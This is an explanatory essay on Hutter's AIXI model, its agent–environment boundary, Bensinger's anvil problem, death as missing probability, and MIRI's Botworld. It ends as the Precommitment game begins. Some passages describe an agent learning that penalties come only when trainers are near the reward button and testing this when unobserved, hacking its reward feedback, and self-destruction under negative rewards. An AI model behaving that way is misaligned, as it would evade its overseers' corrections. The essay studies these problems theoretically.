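# Cartesian dualism in AIXI and what was known of it when Superintelligence appeared

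## What is AIXI, and where does it separate the agent from the world?

AIXI is a mathematical model of how an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power could act well in a world it starts out knowing almost nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in a technical report in 2000 and later wrote a book about it, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The name comes from Hutter's notation, in which the Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the agent's starting probabilities. No computer can run AIXI, and researchers use it as an idealization. LessWrong Wiki's *AIXI* calls it the "perfect rolling sphere" of agent theory.

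The AIXI model places the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent sends out actions and takes in information, but it has no representation of itself as a physical thing that the world could damage or rewrite. Critics call this Cartesian dualism, after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses the dangers of machines more capable than people and describes an ideal agent of the same general type, so how well people understood the problem by the middle of that year matters for reading it.

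### The loop of actions and percepts

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over its whole lifetime. Rewards may be rare. A chess-playing agent might get 1 for winning a game and 0 at every other moment, so it would play very badly if it maximized only the next reward.

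Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes of unlimited length. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a private work tape for its calculations. Hutter specifies that these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so neither machine can read or alter the other's.

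The hard part for a real agent is that it does not know the exact rules of its environment. If it did, it could calculate the best action by working backwards from the last cycle. For each action, it would add the reward in the current cycle to the value of the situation that follows, and average this total over the percepts that might arrive. The value of the current situation is the largest of these averages. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax because it alternates between taking expectations over percepts and maxima over actions.

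### The Solomonoff prior

Hutter lets the agent consider every computable environment at once. Each hypothesis is a program that takes in actions and puts out percepts, and the set of all such programs is AIXI's hypothesis class. To weigh them, Hutter uses a 1964 idea of Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. If a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, is given fair coin flips as its program, the chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), since each bit halves the probability. The Solomonoff prior assigns to any string of data the total probability that random programs would produce it. Data with a short description, such as a million ones in a row, get a high probability, while a million random digits get a tiny one because the shortest program for them has to spell them out.

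Hutter presents the Solomonoff prior as a compromise between Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. The prior keeps them all and gives the simpler ones more weight.

When a percept arrives, AIXI learns by discarding every program that would have produced a different percept. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. This is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, in the special case where each hypothesis either fits the data exactly or fails. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, compare the agent to an ideal scientist who starts with all possible worlds and narrows them down.

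For pure prediction, where the agent's outputs do not affect what comes next, the method's total error is bounded. Suppose a computable process generates a sequence of bits, and the shortest program for the process is K bits long. Solomonoff showed that the expected squared error of his predictor, summed over the entire infinite sequence, is at most about 0.35 × K plus a constant. If K is 1,000, that comes to roughly 350. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero for any computable process.

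### The action rule

AIXI joins the two pieces, planning by expectimax with the Solomonoff prior in place of the unknown rules. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in a single line, but it is easier to follow in two steps. The first gives every possible course of events a weight $W$:

$$W(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

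The second uses these weights to choose the action for the current cycle:

$$\text{action}_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} W(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m) \times (r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

Here $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's lifetime. Actions are written $a$ and percepts $e$, with subscripts giving the cycle number, and $r$ is the reward contained in the percept. The actions and percepts from cycles before $k$ have already occurred. $U$ is the universal Turing machine, $q$ is a program for it that serves as the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of that program in bits.

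The sum in the first line runs over every program $q$ that outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Adding up the weights of those programs gives the probability of those percepts given those actions, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the choice. The second line is easiest to read from the right. The bracket at the end holds the total reward from now until the last cycle. Each Σ further left averages over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for a cycle. The "arg max" at the front gives the action that achieves the maximum, which the agent then performs.

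To illustrate the rule, suppose that an agent has a lifetime of three cycles, two levers to pull, and percepts that consist only of rewards. It considers three programs, whereas AIXI would consider infinitely many.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 bits | 4/2048 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 10 bits | 2/2048 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 11 bits | 1/2048 | 4 | 10 |

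Before any evidence, programs A, B and C have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In the first cycle the agent pulls the left lever and gets 4. Program A would have given 9, so it is ruled out. B and C both fit this result. B is one bit shorter than C and so has twice the weight, which makes their probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

Two cycles remain. For the next pull alone, left is the better choice, because it gives a reward of 4 for certain, while right gives 10 with probability 1/3, an average of 3.33. But the rule takes both remaining cycles into account.

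| Next pull | Reward seen | Probability | Best last pull | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 1 | Left | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Right | 10 | 1/3 | Right | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Right | 0 | 2/3 | Left | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Pulling left is worth 8. Pulling right is worth 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 4, or 9.33, so AIXI pulls right. Right is worth more because the first pull reveals whether B or C is true, and the agent can use that information to choose its second pull. If it had to commit to both pulls in advance, its best choice would be left twice, for 8. The maxima and sums alternate in the formula because AIXI chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, so the value it puts on an action now depends on how it will choose later.

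### AIXItl, the bounded version

Nobody can compute AIXI's choice, because the weight $W$ is a sum over infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce the required output. Hutter therefore constructed AIXItl, a computable variant that considers only programs of at most *l* bits and allows each at most *t* computing steps per cycle.

Hutter considers building AIXItl by removing the long and slow environment programs from AIXI, but rejects that design because the agent would still have to search the whole tree of possible futures by brute force. At chess, it would beat any brute-force player with a given amount of time, but a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

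AIXItl instead searches through programs that are candidate agents. Each one reads the history so far and outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A candidate could get chosen by outputting an enormous estimate, so Hutter admits only programs for which there is a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the reward they would earn on average over the full Solomonoff mixture.

Before its first cycle, AIXItl writes out every string up to a fixed proof length and checks which are valid proofs of this kind. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than *l*. In every cycle, it runs each of these programs on the history for at most *t* steps. If a program doesn't finish, AIXItl sets its claim to zero. It then performs the action of the program with the highest claim and takes in the next percept.

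The computing time per cycle is of the order of 2^l × t. With *l* at only 100 bits, that means about 10^30 programs in each cycle. The initial search through proofs takes time of the order of P² × 2^P, where P is the proof length. Since a proof about a program is typically far longer than the program, this search takes far longer than everything that follows. Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the limits *l* and *t*, in the sense that no such agent can justify a higher claim with a proof of the allowed length. A program that acts brilliantly but has no short proof of its merits is never considered. AIXItl is thus computable but, for practical purposes, as infeasible as AIXI.

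### Where the boundary sits

The separation between agent and world, which this literature calls the Cartesian boundary, is built into several parts of the formula.

AIXI's environment programs take the agent's actions as free inputs. In the expression $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)$, the program $q$ receives the actions and has to account only for the percepts. No hypothesis has to explain why the agent acted as it did, and the agent assigns no probability to its own actions. A physicist would expect the laws of a room with a robot in it to cover the robot's movements too, but AIXI's hypotheses cover only the rest of the room. In a list of possible extensions, Hutter mentioned treating the actions as random variables under the same universal distribution, an alternative he had not yet ruled out.

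The formula has a separate "max" for every cycle from $k$ to $m$, so AIXI evaluates each action on the assumption that the same maximising rule will choose every later action, with the complete history available. The figure of 9.33 in the lever example is correct only if the agent responds in the best way after seeing the 10 or the 0. The formula has no term for a future in which a different program makes the choices, or in which nothing does. The criticism that AIXI could drop an anvil on its own hardware starts from this assumption.

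Hutter does discuss agents whose lifetime is uncertain. If an agent survives each cycle with probability $\gamma < 1$, he suggests multiplying the reward in cycle $k$ by $\gamma^k$, so that distant rewards count for less. But the designer sets $\gamma$, and it stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent's survival is still not part of the environment it learns about.

The environment program can affect the agent only through percepts, which it writes as symbols on the shared tape. It has no access to the agent's memory or to the rule by which the agent chooses. Even an observation that looks like a screwdriver approaching a circuit board is, within the model, just another image, and the rule that processes it does not change. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists perfect memory and the inability to modify itself among the "unrealistic" assumptions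 behind AIXI, along with giant computing resources.

The model's last assumption is that computation uses no resources and nothing can disturb it. The weight 2^(−ℓ) penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, even if it runs for a billion years. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits while AIXI completes an infinite calculation. That calculation gives off no heat, and no hypothesis connects it to a machine that performs it. Hutter regarded the separation of learning speed from computing speed as one of the main insights that made an elegant theory possible, and for his purposes it was. AIXItl limits computing time but keeps the boundary between agent and environment. Its environment also waits for it to finish, and it measures its candidates' claims against the same mixture of environments, with actions as free inputs.

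### A gap between AIXI and its hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses also cannot include an exact copy of AIXI, because each hypothesis is a program that a Turing machine can run, and AIXI is not such a program. Many hypotheses will, however, include approximations of it.

AIXI's hypotheses are "lower semicomputable", which means that a computer can approximate the probabilities they assign from below, through estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. AIXI has to compare actions whose values depend on these probabilities, and rising estimates may never settle a comparison, because the lower one can always overtake later. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, which means that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had done so. But in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial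 Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) cite work from 2018 and write that AIXI may be one rank harder than that in the hierarchy mathematicians use for uncomputable problems, unless an action that is merely close to the best is good enough.

AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its own hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why this is a problem when two AIXI agents interact. Each agent is part of the other's environment, which is therefore no longer lower semicomputable. The true environment is then missing from each agent's hypothesis class, so guarantees that assume its presence no longer apply. Some later versions of the model solve this problem with a theoretical device called a reflective oracle.

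### Why "Cartesian"

Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy (its rule for choosing actions) is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They report that people often compare it to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons. He may study the game closely and become very good at it, but he rightly doesn't suppose that the game is simulating him. An artificial agent in the real world differs from the player because its computations are physical events inside the universe it is trying to predict and control.

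The comparison fits the formula closely. The screen corresponds to the percepts and the buttons to the actions, and the player's brain is absent from the game's code, just as AIXI's own reasoning is absent from the programs it considers. AIXI's dualism lies in how the model divides the problem into agent and environment. The word "dualist" can mislead because Descartes' dualism was a claim about what minds are made of. Hutter makes no such claim, and nothing in the mathematics requires AIXI to be made of any special substance.

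In his early papers, Hutter repeatedly describes AIXI as an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning that it is connected to the environment and interacts with it. In later work, including his own paper with Wyeth, an embedded agent is physically part of the world it reasons about, and AIXI is not embedded in this sense.

### What Hutter claimed, and what he set aside

In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". His main claim was that he expected it to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, measured in cycles. By 2012 he was calling AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his), though he added that it was more a theory or a definition than an algorithm.

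Hutter had proved the more modest result that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He acknowledged that this is a weak property when he called it a necessary condition for optimality. He also showed why no agent can have a much stronger one, using an example with two possible environments. In one, choosing action 1 at the start leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every later cycle, while action 0 leads to "hell", with no reward at all. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must choose blindly, and either first choice leads to hell in one of the two. No agent can therefore be sure of approaching the results of one that knew the rules from the beginning.

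The model also depends a little more on arbitrary choices than Hutter suggests. The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Hutter treats this as minor, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that some choices of machine make the prior "dogmatic".

All of these results concern an agent that stands outside its environment. Hutter discussed giving AIXI a body as a separate topic. In a short passage on "mortal embodied agents" in the 2003 paper, he considers a robot that earns reward for doing its job. Worn parts would make it perform worse and earn less, which gives it a reason to look after itself. Batteries are a harder problem, because the robot may work perfectly until the charge is nearly gone and then stop. Hutter counts this as zero reward from then on, and by that time it is too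 late to learn about recharging. He concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch. It needs some built-in abilities, like animals' reflexes, or a protected childhood, like that of humans. In the same passage, he considers whether AIXI might hack into its own reward feedback, and thinks it would probably resist for the same reason that most people avoid hard drugs.

Nine years later he imagined a humanoid robot with "an AIXI brain" let loose in society and asked, among other things, whether it would take drugs, improve itself, manipulate its teachers or commit suicide. He gave most of these questions a tentative one-line answer and described many of them as essentially unexplored. He also asked whether AIXI is self-aware in a technical sense, which would require it to have and use a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm. He left that question open, along with whether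 an agent can learn self-preservation or must have some of it from birth.

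## Would AIXI drop an anvil on its own head?

The best-known objection to AIXI's dualism is a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the anvil problem. Somebody finds a way to run AIXI, puts it in control of a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that its builders let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, defends the objection in a long dialogue with Xia, a fictional supporter of AIXI who proposes one repair after another.

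The charge rests on AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs. When AIXI predicts what would follow the anvil's blow, a program normally supplies another observation and reward. AIXI therefore treats its destruction as one more input, after which it expects to go on choosing actions.

What AIXI would expect to see after the anvil falls depends on its past. If it has spent its life in a laboratory, Bensinger thinks it would probably expect to see more of the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. Nobody can build AIXI itself, so Bensinger is criticizing any machine built on the same plan, such as AIXItl, which would be a physical object that an anvil could break.

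### An example with ten steps

Suppose the robot has ten steps left. If it leaves the anvil alone, it gets a reward of 0.5 at every step. If it drops the anvil on its own head, it gets a reward of 1 for an interesting result and is then destroyed.

| Choice | First step | Next nine steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the anvil alone | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Drop it, as the planner expects | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
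| Drop it, in fact | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A planner that expects a reward of 0.5 per step whatever it does will drop the anvil if doing so earns 1 on the first step. Over ten steps, it predicts a total of 5.5 if it drops the anvil and 5 if it doesn't. It actually receives only 1, because the anvil destroys it and the later rewards never come.

Now let the planner give some probability *w* to the hypothesis that damage means no more reward. Dropping the anvil is then worth

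$$1 + 4.5\,(1 - w)$$

which is less than 5 once *w* is greater than 1/9. A suspicion of about 11% is enough to save the machine, and the suspicion doesn't have to involve any concept of death. AIXI's hypothesis class certainly contains programs that put out a blank image and a reward of zero forever after the anvil falls. An AIXI researcher who commented anonymously on Bensinger's work argued that there is no real distinction between receiving no observations and receiving "black" every time with a fixed low reward. On this view, AIXI can represent everything about death that matters to its choices.

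The dispute is then about how large *w* would be. Suppose only two programs still fit the robot's history, and they differ only in what they predict after the anvil drops. If the one that predicts zeros is *n* bits longer than the one that predicts more of the same, then *w* is 1/(1 + 2^n). With three extra bits, *w* is exactly 1/9. With four, it is 1/17 and the robot drops the anvil.

Bensinger argues that a program with a special rule for ending the robot's percepts will always need extra bits. The robot has never experienced such an end, so nothing in its history supports the rule, and at least one shorter program will fit the same history without it. He compares AIXI to a person who keeps getting burned while making toast one morning. However bad the burns, that person has little reason to think that the next attempt will end the universe.

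A commenter asked why Bensinger was so sure that the mistaken picture is the shorter one, and this seems to be the weakest point in the argument. AIXI's programs can be complete models of a physical world. A program that simulates the laboratory and reads the robot's percepts off a particular wire needs no special rule about anvils, because the same laws govern the wire and the rest of the room. But it needs some rule for finding the percepts in the simulated world, and that rule might return zeros or garbage once the wire is crushed. Bensinger has shown that some program without an ending is shorter than a given program with one. What AIXI would do depends on the combined weight of all the programs on each side, which nobody has calculated.

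### Traps that catch any learner

The same arithmetic applies if a door replaces the anvil. The robot earns 1 for walking through the door, which locks behind it and leaves it in an empty room with no rewards. Its hardware is intact and it goes on making choices, but it has exchanged 5 for 1. Some of Bensinger's readers concluded that the anvil problem has little to do with dualism, because any agent that learns by trial and error can make a mistake it cannot undo, however well it understands its own body.

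In this debate, an environment is loosely called ergodic if an agent can always recover from its mistakes. The physical world is not ergodic, and neither is Hutter's example of heaven and hell, in which the first choice fixes every later reward. *The Problem with AIXI* quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on AIXI's main guarantee, that its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the rules from the start. The guarantee holds only for sets of environments in which a single policy could achieve this in all of them. The set of all computable environments contains traps and fails that condition, so an AIXI that smashed itself would not contradict any theorem.

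One parent commented that his own children would have maimed or killed themselves by exactly this kind of mistake if he had not been watching them. Bensinger agreed that a realistic view of oneself isn't enough to avoid such accidents. He thought the key question was whether AIXI, if it starts without a conception of death, eventually arrives at one. If it does, he wrote, then his criticism is "very wrong".

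He doubts that it could, because it could not learn about death the way people do. People have never experienced their own death, but they see others die, notice that they are similar to them, and conclude that they can die too. AIXI might watch an anvil flatten an identical robot, but its own percepts would continue, so the event would be just another observation. It has no hypothesis that the robot was running the same computation, since AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class.

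Xia replies that AIXI could still learn that its motor is useful and that broken motors do nothing. Bensinger answers that AIXI might expect to keep affecting the world some other way, perhaps by lifting objects telepathically once its clumsy body is gone. But a program in which objects move without a motor also needs extra bits to describe how, and the robot has no experience of telepathy either, so the preference for short programs counts against AIXI surviving the loss of its body as well as against it ending.

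### Teaching caution with rewards

Hutter suggests controlling AIXI by having a human watch it and operate a reward button. Xia applies this to the anvil. The trainers lower the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift something heavy over its casing, and AIXI learns to avoid doing so. If it expects a penalty of *p* for dropping the anvil, the drop is worth 5.5 − *p*, so any penalty above 0.5 is enough. AIXI also generalises extremely well, so after being penalised for approaching eight dangerous things, it should predict a penalty for approaching a ninth.

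*The Problem with AIXI* gives several reasons why this might fail. The trainers can only penalise dangers they recognise, so AIXI learns to predict what they will notice. If it expects them to miss an exotic threat, it expects no penalty and has no reason to be cautious. Some jobs also require the robot to go near danger. It is easy to keep a robot away from all cliffs, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work on them, where one wrong movement can destroy it without warning.

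Small penalties also give little protection when AIXI sees a chance of a large reward. It might think a large reward could be at the bottom of the cliff, and a penalty of 0.6 on the way down would not stop it from going to check. Bensinger thinks the trainers would have to make it expect a penalty about as large as all the reward it could still earn. In the ten-step example that is about 9, if the most it can earn in a step is 1. He worries that avoiding such a penalty would dominate everything else the agent did.

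AIXI will also notice that penalties come only when people are near the button. If it assigns probability *s* to a penalty of *p*, dropping the anvil is worth 5.5 − *s* × *p*. With a penalty of 0.6, the robot behaves well only while *s* is above 5/6. A penalty of 9 would restrain it even at a probability of 6%, but AIXI can test whether it will be penalized, with little loss of reward, by going slightly too close when nobody is there.

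None of this shows that training is hopeless, and parents face much the same difficulties. But Bensinger denies that such training would make AIXI understand death. A robot that avoids anvils because it expects a penalty has learned a fact about its trainers. Xia says the fear matters more than the reason for it. Bensinger replies that an agent with an accurate picture of its place in the world will find reasons to protect itself under almost any goal, and will extend them to dangers nobody has mentioned. An agent with only the fear can't be relied on to do that.

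### Adding death to the hypotheses

Xia then tries to change AIXI's initial beliefs. One of her proposals is to delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death. This is difficult because the programmers would have to list in advance every sequence of camera pixels that a robot might see just before its destruction. Some versions of AIXI ignore all rewards after a fixed date, but that doesn't help, because the programmer sets the date and an accident can happen long before it.

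A special output called DEATH is much easier to define. The programmers would add the symbol to the alphabet used for percepts in hypotheses and throw out every program that outputs anything else after it. They could also add programs that halt. Bensinger accepts that halting resembles the end of experience quite closely, but his objection about program length applies again. An agent that has seen only 0s and 1s has no evidence for the new symbol, and programs that never use it are shorter.

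Xia points out that a Solomonoff predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 would consider 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on a likely continuation. Bensinger concedes that such a predictor can expect endless zeros when the data lead towards them, but he doubts that a robot's memories just before a fatal fall would resemble a countdown. In the robot's experience, every run of zeros has ended and every punishment has stopped.

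Her strangest idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Bensinger thinks this false belief would spread into other predictions and make the agent's behavior hard to predict. If it did not spread, AIXI might eventually work out that its creators had only put it in the simulation for a while, and that dropping an anvil on itself would not send it back.

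### Learning from smaller injuries

An agent can learn from partial damage, though not from its own total destruction. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue imagined one AIXI agent running on several machines in different cities that share data. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After a few such losses, a simple rule covers them all, which is that a broken machine provides no more input and actions sent to it have no effect. The rule needs no extra bits to cover the loss of every machine at once. In the example, this evidence ought to push *w* well above 1/9. Another reader replied that the agent would still have to connect a blank screen with failure to reach its goals. That is less of a problem for AIXI if its rewards fell with each loss, because reward is its only goal.

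Hutter's view is close to this. His co-author Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop the anvil. Hutter argues that people believed for centuries that they had immaterial souls, and they mostly got along fine. The comparison slightly overstates the case for AIXI, since humans also feel pain, and people born without that sense do injure themselves badly. Wyeth and Hutter eventually traced their disagreement to AIXI's definition, because the standard formula does not specify what AIXI should do after a history that includes an action it would not have chosen.

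Suppose engineers interfere with the robot's circuits so that it raises its left arm when AIXI's rule selected the right. One way to extend AIXI is to have it accept the recorded action as given and plan from there. It then resembles a player who takes over a game from a clumsy friend and doesn't treat the friend's bad moves as evidence about the rules. Such an agent would not learn that its choices depend on its circuits, and Wyeth thinks it might destroy itself.

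The other way is to have AIXI recompute the action it would have chosen at each past step and compare it with the movement it sees in the mirror. The two differ whenever the engineers interfere, so AIXI can learn that certain physical events stop its choices from taking effect, and that an anvil on the same circuits would probably do so permanently. Engineers could teach it this with small, harmless interventions before giving it a strong arm.

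Wyeth expects this version to avoid the anvil, with some guidance from its builders. His argument is informal at the crucial step, and it assumes that the hardware computes the ideal choice correctly whenever nobody is tampering with it. He also grants Bensinger's central claim, accepting that even this agent cannot literally believe that a physical object makes its choices. But the agent has a model of how events in the world corrupt its actions, which may be all it needs to avoid anvils.

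### Death as missing probability

AIXI's standard hypothesis class already contains programs that produce some percepts and then nothing more, although the dialogue treats such programs as something the designers would have to add. No algorithm can remove them all. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If there are only two possible percepts and AIXI gives them 0.6 and 0.3, 0.1 is missing. Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure.

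*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes that the missing part is AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Formally, an agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If the next percept never comes, the rule has no input and produces no more actions, and it seems natural to call this death.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every later step. The proof adds a death percept to the environment, gives it the missing probability and makes it repeat forever. Since this percept always carries a reward of 0, the value of every plan stays the same. In the ten-step example, *w* can therefore be the probability that goes missing when the anvil falls. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively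 about death without an explicit representation of it, which contradicts Bensinger's charge. Bensinger had already answered a similar point in 2014. He wrote that a program that halts is a prediction that everything comes to an end, whereas a real death leaves behind a world without the agent.

The result depends on how AIXI's rewards are added up. The definition that Martin and colleagues use counts the rewards an agent collects before it dies. In the one-line rule from Hutter's 2012 paper, only programs that produce percepts up to the last cycle have any weight, so a life that ends early contributes nothing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the two definitions of value differ only when some probability is missing. Under the one-line rule, dropping the anvil is worth 5.5 × (1 − *w*), and the robot refrains once *w* is above 1/11.

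### What happens when all rewards are negative

Adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices. If each option lasts ten steps and every reward falls by 1, each total falls by 10 and the ranking stays the same. Death is an exception, because its implicit reward stays at 0 while the other rewards change.

| Scale of rewards | Leave the anvil alone | Drop it and die |
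|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | −5 | 0 |
| −1 to 0, with death also moved down to −1 a step | −5 | −9 |

Death is the worst outcome for the agent on the original scale but the best on the shifted one, where every step of life brings a reward of zero or less. The last row shows that this reversal comes entirely from keeping the value of death fixed. When that value is lowered along with the other rewards, the agent leaves the anvil alone again.

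Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent called AIμ, which maximises reward as AIXI does but knows the true rules of its environment from the start. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value above zero, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

These two theorems do not cover AIXI itself, which has to estimate the risk, but the example suggests how the reversal would apply to it. On the shifted scale, dropping the anvil is worth −4.5 × (1 − *w*), which is more than −5 for every value of *w*. The robot would therefore drop the anvil however strongly it suspected that doing so would kill it, and the more certain it was of dying, the more attractive the anvil would be. Penalising a robot for every fault without ever rewarding it positively would give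 it a reason to destroy itself.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this deliberately. An agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to shut itself down once it became capable enough, and might do so before it improved itself into something dangerous. They call the proposal tentative and note that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. It would have no reason to destroy itself in a way that spared the people nearby.

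### How survival misleads AIXI

AIXI learns about risks from its own history, which includes only cycles it survived. For example, AIXI might be in an environment where each cycle carries a 10% chance of death. Suppose it starts with equal belief in this risky environment and in a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions. The probability of surviving a cycle is 1 in the safe environment and 0.9 in the risky one, so each cycle AIXI survives shifts its belief toward the safe one. After 20 cycles, its belief in the risky environment has fallen from 50% to about 11%, although each cycle still carries a 10% chance of death.

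Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's belief in the true, risky environment can never rise relative to its belief in the safe counterpart, because the only event that would favour the risky one is the agent's death, from which it learns nothing. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero in the long run.

This does not apply to risks that AIXI avoids. In the paper's words, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence against the danger and may believe in it forever.

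This means that if AIXI initially suspects the anvil is dangerous, the suspicion can last as long as AIXI avoids the anvil. The result also casts some doubt on Xia's plan to train the robot with hardware modifications that are barely safe. AIXI can learn from a pattern of visible damage, but if the modifications risk destroying the robot and leave no trace when it survives, each success makes AIXI more confident that they are harmless.

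### Does missing probability mean death?

Missing probability is now usually interpreted as death, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts this interpretation. A month after that paper, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) questioned it in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, saying they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop producing output simply because it is a bad predictor. They propose that the missing probability could equally well represent ignorance, meaning that AIXI has no view about how to divide that probability among the possible futures.

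An agent that treats the gap as ignorance needs a rule for making decisions without exact probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which fills the gap with the worst continuation the possible rewards allow. When rewards run from 0 to 1, that continuation is 0 forever, and the agent chooses exactly as it would if the gap meant death. When they run from −1 to 0, it is −1 forever. Dropping the anvil and then receiving no percepts is worth −9, as in the last row of the table, so death is no longer attractive.

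The best action can also depend on the reading when all rewards are positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on. Choosing the safe action every time is worth 1. If missing probability means death, choosing the risky action every time is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the pessimist still assumes a reward of at least 1 in every cycle, because the environment has no lower reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

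Wyeth and Hutter describe their work as exploratory and admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An agent could instead discard the silent programs and scale up the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, a method that goes back to Solomonoff. No probability would then be missing after the anvil falls, so the robot's caution would depend entirely on programs that keep producing percepts and predict low rewards.

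## What can AIXI not do when success requires changing its own program?

Under its formula, AIXI plans as if the same maximising rule will make every later choice, even after an action that would erase its program or replace it with a better one. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that AIXI assumes that its future versions will behave well.

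This assumption is reasonable for AIXI, which already has unlimited computing power and so has no need to make itself cleverer. In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a physical agent can have other reasons to change its program. He described two games in which the agent's program itself affects the result, and expected a physical version of AIXI to do worse at them than a much simpler machine.

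### A world where robots can read each other's code

One of the games takes place in Botworld, a simulated world that Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein built for studying agents that modify themselves. MIRI describes Botworld as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. Robots move between the cells, carry items and inspect one another. Each robot has a register machine, a simple computer that stores its program and data in numbered registers. Unlike the private work tape in Hutter's model, this computer is part of the grid, and other robots can read its contents.

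In *Exploring Botworld*, Soares explains that he and Fallenstein wanted to test agent designs in situations that existing theories handle clumsily, such as when somebody else can read an agent's source code or when an agent spreads itself over several machines.

Soares first sketched a simple case for a reader who doubted that AIXI had a special problem. A robot in the next cell holds a valuable item, and it will bring the item over only if your robot has replaced its own program with the shortest program that never does anything. If your robot runs AIXI, it can stay idle on every step, exactly as the shortest idle program would, but the other robot looks at the code, finds AIXI and keeps the item. Soares concluded that AIXI wrongly expects to do as well as any program whose actions it copies.

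Another reader objected that AIXI is a learning agent and shouldn't be expected to do well in a single three-step game. Soares's full version therefore lets the agent play any number of times.

### The Precommitment game

The grid has two cells and the game lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After the fifth step, the player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying. Omega has shields, and Rob doesn't have time to break through them and take the cargo by force.

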